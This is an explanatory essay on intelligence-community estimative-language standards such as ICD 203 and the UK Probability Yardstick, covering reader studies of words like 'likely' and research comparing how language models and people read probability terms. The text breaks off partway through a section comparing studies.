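# Intelligence estimative language standards and the labelling of AI-generated analysis

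## What the standards require and what they were written to prevent

In an intelligence assessment, government analysts tell an official what is probably happening somewhere the official cannot observe, and what may happen next. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings or inspect its missiles, so he or she relies on an intelligence service that can. Martin's *AI and Expertise* therefore describes intelligence as "a delegation by decisionmakers of their senses and sense-making". Intelligence services report and make judgments, but in the United States they do not recommend policy, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies.

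Readers of an intelligence assessment can seldom check the evidence themselves, so they rely heavily on the assessment's wording. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets three rules for that wording. US analysts must state how likely an event is in fixed terms such as "likely" or "very unlikely", each of which stands for a range of percentages. They must report separately how confident they are, meaning how well founded the judgment is. They must also make clear which statements are information, which are assumptions and which are judgments.

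Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, now draft some of this material. A model can follow all three rules exactly, since this mostly means picking words from a short list. But it is much less clear whether a reader would learn the truth from the result.

### The Iraq estimate and the 2004 Act

Congress called for analytic standards in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. Thomas Fingar, who ran the resulting reforms as the first deputy director of national intelligence for analysis, writes in *From Mandate to Results* (2024) that the September 11 attacks and the war in Iraq triggered the Act. The rules about wording respond most directly to the intelligence failure over Iraq.

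In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a document meant to give the whole intelligence community's most authoritative view of a subject. In it, they stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). The United States invaded the following March. Nobody had found any such weapons by July 2004, when the Senate's intelligence committee reported on the affair (PBS, *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*, 2004).

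The committee's staff had spent a year comparing the estimate's sentences with the underlying reporting, drawing on more than 200 interviews and over 30,000 pages of documents. They found that most of the major judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by," that reporting. The committee's second conclusion, reprinted by OnTheIssues, was that the agencies had failed to explain the uncertainties behind the judgments to policymakers.

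Several headings in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) repeat sentences from the estimate itself. One of them, "Baghdad Has Chemical Weapons", gives no likelihood and isn't marked as a conclusion. Another begins "Although We Have Little Specific Information on Iraq's CW Stockpile" (CW is chemical weapons) and puts the stockpile at "probably" 100 metric tons or more and "possibly" as much as 500. A reader of both sentences could not tell whether the first reported something a source had seen or something analysts had inferred, or what likelihood "probably" meant in the second.

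The committee remarked that an analyst can do meticulous, skilful work and be completely wrong, or careless work and be completely right. Labelling the stockpile as an inference from thin reporting would not have made the estimate correct, but readers would have known how little evidence supported it.

Section 1019 of the Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, ordered regular reviews of finished intelligence. Reviewers should check, among other things, whether products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments" and whether they separate underlying intelligence from analysts' assumptions and judgments. The Act left the choice of vocabulary to the agencies. The first ICD 203 followed on 21 June 2007, and the present one replaced it on 2 January 2015. Later amendments have dealt with annual training and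 an ombuds office where analysts can bring complaints about bias or political pressure.

Fingar calls most of the requirements a repackaging of longstanding practice, though some agencies resisted them, and one of the largest put up almost insurmountable resistance to training its new analysts alongside those from other agencies. ICD 203 is therefore largely a record of the habits of people who read the reporting and then form a view. Its wording assumes such a person throughout, referring to "the analyst's confidence" and "analysts' assumptions".

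### Seven bands of likelihood

ICD 203 sets five broad standards for analysis, including objectivity and timeliness. The fifth contains nine tradecraft standards on how analysts source, reason and word a product, and the second of these includes the rule on likelihood. An analyst who expresses a probability must use one of two sets of terms, both tied to the same seven probability bands. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out Britain's scale, the Probability Yardstick. The table pairs the two scales in order, from least to most likely.

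| US band | US terms, first set | US terms, second set | UK band | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote | above 0 to about 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable | about 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable | about 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds | about 40% to below 50% | realistic possibility |
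| 55–80% | likely | probable | about 55–75% | likely or probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable | about 80–90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain | about 95% to below 100% | almost certain |

ICD 203 strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of probability terms. A product that mixes sets must carry a disclaimer that the paired terms indicate the same probability.

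The US and UK scales treat the boundaries between bands differently. Neighbouring US bands touch, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely", and the directive has no rule for choosing between them. The UK bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who arrives at 78% has to choose the band above or below. The gaps avoid arguments over whether 79% and 81% deserve different words, but they leave some probabilities without a term, including exactly 50%, which falls between "realistic possibility" and "likely". The scales also differ in the middle of the range. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, and a minister would probably interpret those phrases differently.

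The UK government uses a fixed scale of terms instead of exact figures because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. It adds that a fixed scale discourages sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like a judgment without making one. Letting writers choose their own terms had already caused confusion by 1951, when the CIA's Sherman Kent discovered that colleagues who had agreed on the wording of an estimate meant very different odds by it.

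### Confidence in a sentence of its own

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence, in ICD 203, describes the basis for the judgment: its logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Two judgments can share the same likelihood but differ widely in confidence. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign election between two candidates might also give each an even chance, but should do so with low confidence.

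The directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. An invented example that breaks the rule is "We have high confidence that the ceasefire is likely to hold." A hurried reader will take "high confidence" as strengthening "likely" and conclude that the ceasefire is nearly safe. Analysts may state the two in separate sentences: "The ceasefire will probably hold through March. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one source whose access we could not confirm."

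The directive gives "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level but does not define the levels. British practice is more explicit. Analysts use an evaluation tool to rate confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. A supporting statement then gives the specific source of the remaining uncertainty. Even so, analysts and scholars have long disputed what a confidence level measures.

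### Information, assumption, judgment

The third tradecraft standard requires analysts to distinguish clearly between the intelligence information they used and what they added. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions", but it does not define information.

In the ceasefire case, the information is satellite images showing artillery twenty kilometres behind the line. The judgment is that the ceasefire will probably hold. This judgment depends on an assumption that no report establishes, which is that the local commanders will obey the capital. An analyst must state an assumption openly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges an important gap in the information, and should explain how the judgment would change if the assumption proved false. Here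 the analyst should explain that if the commanders act on their own, the artillery's position is very weak evidence that the ceasefire will hold.

This rule bears most directly on "Baghdad Has Chemical Weapons" and is the hardest of the three to apply mechanically. A clerk could check an analyst's likelihood terms against the approved table, but someone has to go back to the source to confirm that a sentence is information.

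### Scoring a probability

The eighth tradecraft standard requires accurate judgments, worded so that their "clarity of meaning permits assessment for accuracy". The directive prescribes no method for that assessment, but forecasting researchers have several. Three of their terms are needed to compare human analysts with language models.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Under the US table, between 55% and 80% of the events an agency calls "likely" should happen. If nearly all of them do, the agency is underconfident, and its readers are learning less than they could.

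Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

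Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 70%, 90% and 20%, and only the first two happen, the score is (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2²) / 3, or about 0.047. A forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

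The forecaster in the rainy town who always says 30% scores 0.21. A rival who says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one gets a better score, 0.16, despite being poorly calibrated (it always rains after "60%" and never after "40%"). You therefore can't tell from a single score which fault a forecaster has, and the faults need different remedies. Stretching the rival's numbers towards 0 and 100 would correct them, but no such adjustment helps the forecaster who always says 30%.

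To score a judgment expressed in words, an evaluator has to convert the word back into a number, usually the midpoint of its band in the fixed table. The midpoint for "likely" is 67.5%, but the word covers anything from 55% to 80%, so the conversion loses some precision.

### How far AI-generated analysis has gone

"AI-generated analysis" covers a range of practices. A model may only summarise reports for an analyst to edit, or tidy the prose of an assessment the analyst wrote. It may also draft the key judgments, which an analyst then accepts or changes, or write the whole assessment. A reader of the labels needs to know where the word "likely" came from. In a summary, it may come from the original report, unless the model replaced the report's term with a near-synonym from another probability band. In a drafted judgment, the model proposes the word, and the analyst adopts it by leaving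 it unchanged.

By late 2026, US agencies were working at several points along this range. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described a ChatGPT-like application, built by the CIA and fed with open-source data, that thousands of analysts were using. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written with no human involvement, but Defense One's fuller account of the speech does not say this. It also does not give the report's subject or indicate whether the report contained judgments, so the milestone's significance is hard to assess.

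Ellis plans to put AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic software, where they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Ellis also promised that the tools would not do analysts' thinking for them. That promise is in some tension with having AI help draft key judgments, which contain an assessment's main likelihood terms and confidence levels. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

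Since then, agencies have been under pressure to move faster. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered them to buy AI more quickly, and the National Security Agency has planned a reorganisation that includes a centre for AI (Collins (2026), *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). The CIA's director promised to take "smart risks" rather than wait for a risk-free approach, while insisting that "only people can decide which path to follow" (Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). That spring, the US military had already come close to acting on a false report made with AI (Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). No agency appears to have published what share of its finished assessments contain judgments written by a model.

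AI-generated analysis is still governed by rules written for people. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, the intelligence community's directive on AI, refers the problem of analytic bias to ICD 203, which does not mention AI, although there are proposals to amend it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Approved likelihood terms and a crisp confidence statement would presumably make these assessments sound more authoritative still, whether or not they had any basis.

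### What a label must do

Four requirements on a label follow from the directive's text and purpose, and each of them can be put to a language model.

A label must mean the same thing to the writer and the reader. ICD 203 treats this as part of accuracy, which means the customer should receive the message the analyst intended. An analyst can explain afterwards what they meant, but for a model, researchers need a substitute for intent. They usually use its stated confidence, which is the probability or hedge it writes when asked how sure it is. If a model writes "likely" but gives 90% when asked for a number, the word misleads anyone who reads it by the US table.

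The label must also be accurate. Calibration and discrimination measure its accuracy, and the test is the same for a person and a machine, given enough questions with known outcomes.

A label must also rest on the basis it claims. "High confidence" is a claim about sources and reasoning, so the confidence level should drop if the best source is removed. A sentence marked as information should match an existing report that contains that information. A model could meet the previous requirement, with probabilities that are right on average, and still fail this one because its confidence statements merely imitate those in published estimates.

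A judgment must also be open to checking. Before the event, readers must be able to trace the stated reasons back to the sources, and afterward they must be able to compare the judgment with what happened. "The ceasefire will probably hold through March" allows the later check, whereas "The ceasefire may come under strain" is consistent with almost any outcome. A person or a model can write the vague version equally well.

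## How readers understand words such as "likely"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent himself put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

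In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls that he then asked the board members who had agreed to the sentence what odds they had meant. Each gave a different answer, ranging from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. About twenty specialists had worked over the draft, and it was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, so Kent began to wonder whether the board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on its meaning. This disagreement among the writers troubled him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. Even a careful reader could not have worked out the board's odds from the phrase, because its members had not settled on any.

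### Kent's scale

Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and kept only five grades of probability.

| Kent's term | Centre | Margin | Resulting range |
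|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

On Kent's scale, "likely" was an accepted synonym for "probable", so it meant a higher range of probabilities than the 55–80% in today's US directive. The scale had no term for a 15% chance. Kent left "possible" off the scale. Analysts were to reserve it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. They were never to put an adjective in front of it.

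Some colleagues admired the chart and pinned it to their walls, while others laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents "poets". He said they thought a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general impression, and they wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for their flavour. He conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss the precise meaning a careful writer intends. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. A CIA introduction to Kent's essay acknowledges that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail", although ICD 203 now puts numbers beside its terms. Most of the later experiments in effect test whether readers miss the meaning a writer intends.

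### Surveys of officials and officers

The CIA printed Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, directly after Kent's essay. Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a percentage in steps of ten, and the policy officers did the same for a shorter list. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one.

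"Likely" passed the test, with 83% of analysts within ten points of 70%, and "almost certainly" did better, at 99%. "Serious possibility" failed, with answers ranging from about 25% to 95%. Analysts agreed more on their working vocabulary than Kent's anecdote would suggest, but the test was lenient, since a term could pass even if almost a third of respondents placed it outside a twenty-point range. Wark also reported that policy officers, who read the analysts' work, consistently gave lower figures than the analysts did. Analysts most often put "highly likely" at 90%, and policy officers at 80%.

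NATO intelligence analysts later ran a tighter test on 23 officers, ranging in rank from squadron leader to lieutenant general, who were used to reading intelligence. Each officer read a series of sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the likelihood term, and wrote down the percentage he understood each to mean. Most of them agreed on "better than even". Their answers varied widely on most other phrases, and many fell outside Kent's ranges even though the officers knew his scale. Popular accounts, including *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It* (2018), credit Kent with this survey, but he based his table on his and Foster's judgment, not on a survey.

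The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 such studies, covering 52 expressions, in 1990. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares language models with the pooled figures and reports that different populations broadly agreed on most of the expressions. This is compatible with the scatter among the NATO officers, because two groups can both average 70% for "likely" while individuals within each group answer anything from 50% to 90%. A stable average is therefore an unreliable guide to how an individual official will interpret the word in an assessment.

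### Why "possible" splits readers

"Possible" was the clear exception in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. Answers bunched in two places, near zero and near 50%.

Kent had already described two ways of using "possible". In the strict sense, which he preferred, an event is possible if its probability is above zero and below one. In everyday speech, "possible" comes last in the series "certain, probable, possible" and means a low chance, perhaps below 20%, 30% or 40%. People who use the word in the everyday sense will naturally give a low number. Those who use it in the strict sense have no particular number in mind, and if they must give one on a questionnaire, the middle of the scale is an obvious choice. When a respondent marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded their mean, so "anywhere from 10 to 90" became 50. Some of the answers near 50% may therefore not be estimates.

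Professionals also disagreed about the word "possible". Military attachés graded the content of reports on a numbered scale that put "possibly true" midway between "probably true" and "doubtful". Photo-interpreters would call an installation a "possible" missile site, for example, when the evidence suggested that this was its most likely function. Kent would have called that "probable". "Could", which Kent listed as a synonym for "possible", causes the same trouble. One intelligence analyst, with a colleague's help, wrote that a ceasefire was holding but could be broken within a week, and both believed they agreed on what this meant. The analyst later explained that it meant a 30% chance, but the colleague had thought the chance was 80%.

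ICD 203 leaves "possible" out of its list of terms. The British scale includes "realistic possibility", the sort of adjective-and-noun pair that Kent wanted to ban, though the British government has assigned it a range of probabilities.

### Does a published table help?

A fixed table of terms solves Kent's problem only if readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this with 924 members of the public, more than half of them in Australia. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One group saw only the words, a second could click on a link to the ICD 203 table, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Participants then gave the lowest, best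 and highest probability they thought the report's authors had in mind.

The main score was the overlap between a participant's range and the official range, divided by the total span the two covered. If a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the score is 53%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this score penalizes readers for being precise. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60%, even though that whole range lies inside the official 55–80%. They rescored the data by the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official band. Overlap rose in every group, but the ranking hardly changed.

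| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimate inside official band, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| a link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| the range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| the range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The published table helped only a little, mainly because people did not look at it. Fewer than half of those who had the link clicked on it, and those who did clicked for an average of two sentences out of eight. Even among those who opened the table, overlap on Wintle's measure reached only 44%. These were volunteers filling in a survey, and an official who reads assessments every day might learn the bands over time. The NATO officers give some reason to doubt this, since they knew Kent's scale and did not follow it.

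A later experiment used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" 10–40%. The 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. The forecast expressed the probability as a word, a numerical range, or both. Among participants who had first seen NATO's full table, only 40% of those given the word alone made a best estimate within the official range, compared with 69% of those given the range, with or without the word.

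When readers saw only the word, their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, and both were close to 50%. Nearly a quarter of these readers answered exactly 50%, compared with about 3% of those who saw only the range. Many of them probably meant "I don't know", though the forecast also mentioned "half" of the civilians, which may have prompted some to answer 50%. Giving the range in brackets does not fully solve the problem, since about three in ten readers gave a best estimate outside a range stated in the forecast.

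### Fitting the bands to the readers

An agency could adjust its official bands to match how people already use the words, instead of teaching readers the existing bands. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each multiple of ten, from 0% to 100%, matched each of eight phrases. The averaged ratings gave each phrase a curve that peaked at its best-fitting number. They set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where the two curves crossed.

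The researchers then tested the fitted bands on 27 British analysts. The analysts' readings fell inside these bands 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the official US bands and 56% for the scale that Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most phrases, the British analysts' readings were closer to the US scale than to their own.

The gain is real but narrower than those figures suggest. Much of it came from the ends of the scale, where the US bands are only four points wide. The British analysts' readings of "remote chance" peaked at 17% on average, and their readings of "almost certainly" at 89%, both outside the official bands of 1–5% and 95–99%. The rating method probably exaggerated the mismatch, because it used multiples of ten and neither band contains one. When Ho and colleagues dropped the two extreme terms, the US scale did about as well as the fitted one.

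Matching the probability bands to how people already use the words would also leave agencies without a good term for rare events. If agencies define "remote chance" by how readers understand it, an analyst who puts the chance of a nuclear accident at 2% has no term that readers will take to be that low. Wintle and colleagues suggest that agencies may have to reserve some words for extreme probabilities, regardless of how people intuitively understand them.

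A table's design matters too. The UN's climate panel defines "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Ho and colleagues found that British and Australian readers with access to that table still gave best estimates inside the official range only about a quarter of the time. The US bands do not overlap in this way, which may be one reason Wintle's participants did so much better.

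### Negative words

"Unlikely" was the worst understood of Wintle's four terms. Mandel and Irwin's rescoring confirmed this, with an overlap of 56% for "unlikely" and 67% for "likely". The position of the official band may partly explain the result. ICD 203 puts "unlikely" at 20–45%, but Wintle's participants placed it at 29% on average when they read it in a sentence and 22% when they saw it alone. Wark's analysts had most often chosen 20%. Readers tend to place the word in the lower part of the band or at its lower edge, and many go below it.

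Readers also disagree more about negative terms than about positive ones, and shifting the band would not change that. The standard deviation of best estimates, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Smithson and others that also found less precision with negative wording, whether or not the average changed.

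Wintle and colleagues offer two explanations for why readers agree less on "unlikely" than on "likely". "Likely" prompts readers to think of reasons why the event would happen, whereas "unlikely" directs their attention away from the event without indicating what would happen instead, so they have less to base a number on. People also notice things that happen more than things that don't, so they get less practice judging how often unlikely events occur. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Professional experience may reduce the difference, since 80% of Wark's analysts agreed on "unlikely", nearly as many as on "likely".

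Negative wording affects decisions as well as estimates. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it was effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. Kent noted that a 30% chance of something grave is important intelligence, but that an analyst who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. He advised using a few more words to describe it.

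### The cost of a wide band

Readers who follow the official table can still reach opposite decisions. Suppose two officials each have to send an aid convoy over a mountain road, and both read that rebels are "likely" to close the road this week. A detour costs an extra $70,000. If the convoy takes the road and the rebels close it, spoiled food and lost time will cost $100,000. The detour is therefore worth paying for only if the chance of closure is above 70%, and the officials may disagree about whether "likely" means a chance that high.

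The first official takes "likely" to mean 60%. The expected loss on the mountain road is then 0.6 × $100,000, or $60,000, which is less than the detour costs, so the convoy takes the road. The second official takes "likely" to mean 80%, expects to lose $80,000, and pays for the detour. Both readings fit the US band of 55–80%. The officials could still choose differently if "55–80%" were printed beside the word, because the detour is worth its cost only when the chance is above 70%, which lies inside the range. If the analyst believed the chance was 78% and had said so, both officials would have chosen the detour.

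The Brier score gives a more general measure of the loss. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable because it depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. An analyst who correctly believes the chance is 78% but can say only "likely" in effect states the band's midpoint, 67.5%. This adds a penalty of 0.105², or about 0.011, to the unavoidable 0.172, making the score about 6% worse. If true chances are spread evenly across the band, the average penalty is about 0.005.

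These losses are small, and they almost vanish at the ends of the scale, where the bands are narrow. But the Brier score understates how much differences there can matter. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, and that fivefold difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to insure against a catastrophe.

### Words or numbers

Irwin and Mandel (2022) observe in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* that intelligence organisations still state likelihood in words rather than numbers. The usual defence, which the British government shares, is that numbers would convey false precision. The penalty calculated above assumes that the analyst's 78% is right. If analysts cannot tell a 60% event from a 75% one, the extra digits are noise and rounding them away loses no information.

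Forecasts with known outcomes can be used to test whether fine distinctions in probability carry information. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took a large collection of geopolitical forecasts and rounded the numerical probabilities to the few levels that common verbal terms allow, including the terms US analysts use. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Wintle and colleagues cite further evidence that forecasters of similar events can distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, whereas ICD 203 provides seven. So distinctions that Kent thought too fine to keep seem to contain usable information, though this does not show that every analyst's second digit is meaningful. Writers can also mark a number as approximate, since "about 70%" claims less precision than "70%" but is still more informative than "likely".

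Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers, which largely contradicts another objection, that customers dislike numbers. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* found that participants used words more often when the uncertainty came from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers more often when it came from known frequencies. Much of that difference disappeared when the researchers made the two sorts of uncertainty equally precise. People may therefore choose words mainly because their knowledge is vague.

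Experts in other fields are also reluctant to state explicit probabilities. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes climate scientists who resisted doing so even after readers had overestimated how certain their vague forecasts were.

Numbers also help readers who have to calculate, for example to work out the chance that two separate forecasts both come true. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, by Mandel, Tran and colleagues, found that people did these calculations more accurately with single numbers than with words. Ranges such as ".70 to .80" gave no advantage over words, so a bracketed range helps readers understand what "likely" means but doesn't make it easier to calculate with. Mandel and his co-author Mandeep Dhami had both worked on the fitted bands, but the group recommends precise numbers wherever computation matters.

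The evidence on credibility is more mixed. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, confirmed an earlier finding that forecasters who use numbers keep more credibility when they give an event a low probability and it happens anyway. But when a low-probability forecast turned out to be right, forecasters who used words kept more credibility, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference, so analysts can't count on numbers to protect their reputations. Collins and Mandel also found that verbal terms conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the reverse. This is awkward for US agencies that use verbal terms, because they are not supposed to recommend policy.

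At least one intelligence service has run a long trial of adding numbers to likelihood terms. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had a Canadian unit print a score out of ten after each term, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that members of the unit resisted at first, especially to percentages, because they feared readers would think someone had calculated the figures scientifically. Barnes says they grew used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them. He had a stake in the scheme because he was promoting it, but the unit did keep using it for eight years.

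## How language models use and interpret the same words

The writer of an assessment turns a probability into a word, and the reader turns the word back into a probability. When a language model drafts the judgment, the model does the first step and an official still does the second. Either step can introduce an error, and an official who ends up with the wrong figure can't tell which one did.

Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example that a model might write "likely" for an 80% chance, while a human reader takes the word to mean about 65%. Suppose a model puts the chance that rebels will close the mountain road at 80% and writes "likely". The official routing an aid convoy reads this as 65%. The detour is worthwhile only from 70%, so the official sends the convoy over the mountain. If the model's 80% is right, the expected loss on the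 mountain road is $80,000, against $70,000 for the detour, so the misreading costs $10,000 on average. It also adds (0.80 − 0.65)², or 0.0225, to the expected Brier score, which would be 0.16 without the misreading.

Both 80% and 65% fall within the US band for "likely", so neither side broke a rule. ICD 203 would also have allowed "very likely" for 80%. People read that phrase as about 85% on average, according to a table compiled in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). With that wording, the official would probably have paid for the detour.

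Errors can also cancel out. If the model's estimate is 80% but the true chance is 65%, the official who misreads "likely" as 65% gets the right figure by luck. Correcting the wording without correcting the model's probability would then leave the official worse informed.

### Giving a model a word and asking for a number

In most experiments, researchers give the model a likelihood term and ask what probability the term means. The results matter because a model that summarises reports has to interpret other people's likelihood terms, but they are only indirect evidence of how a model chooses words when it writes.

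Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, inserted 17 phrases into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked language models for the probability that the event would happen. *npj Complexity* published the work in 2026, but the models tested are old: GPT-3.5, a 2023 version of GPT-4, two small Llama models from Meta, and ERNIE-4.0 from the Chinese company Baidu. The human readings came from an existing survey of 123 people reached through social media.

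GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4's on 12. *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, Ballon's university article about the published version, gives the figure as 13. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It differed by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely" and by 15 for "likely", all three of which are official US terms. GPT-3.5, the older model, generally matched people more closely than GPT-4 did.

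In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues published more reassuring results from a test of 19 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model eleven expressions, with no surrounding sentence, and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's pooled human figures. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people place them.

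Between those fixed points, the models gave higher numbers than people. The paper's abstract mentions this upward shift only for negative expressions such as "unlikely", but the detailed results show it for positive ones too. The shift was about 2 points larger for negative expressions, a difference the researchers regard as suggestive rather than established. If models mean the same thing by these words when writing as when reading, a person who sees "unlikely" in a model's draft will infer a lower chance than the model's own figure, and will be falsely reassured if the event is an attack.

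Petridis and colleagues also added up each model's probabilities for opposite terms. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would sum to 100%. The models' averages sum to about 96%, but people's sum to 85%. This difference could cause trouble when a model edits an analyst's prose. By the models' averages, "the ceasefire is likely to collapse" and "the ceasefire is unlikely to hold" imply nearly the same chance of collapse. By the human averages, the second wording implies a chance 15 points higher, so an edit that looks purely stylistic could change what the reader concludes.

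The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. Part of this gap may come from the choice of human data. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a human average of 42%, with uses and readings from 17% to 89%, and the table that Duan and colleagues compiled gives 46%.

Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but did not remove the upward shift. It also introduced some mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and in one trial gave "impossible" a 90% chance. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, estimated the probability that anyone would type the prompt, and so rated "almost certain" at 1%.

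### Why the two studies give different impressions

The age of the models probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, also tested GPT-4 and found it close to human norms. They asked 94 people and ten models to interpret 14 expressions. GPT-4's average readings were 4.6 points from the human averages, while individual people were 8.9 points away. GPT-4 can therefore differ from people on most phrases and still be closer to the average reader than a typical person is.

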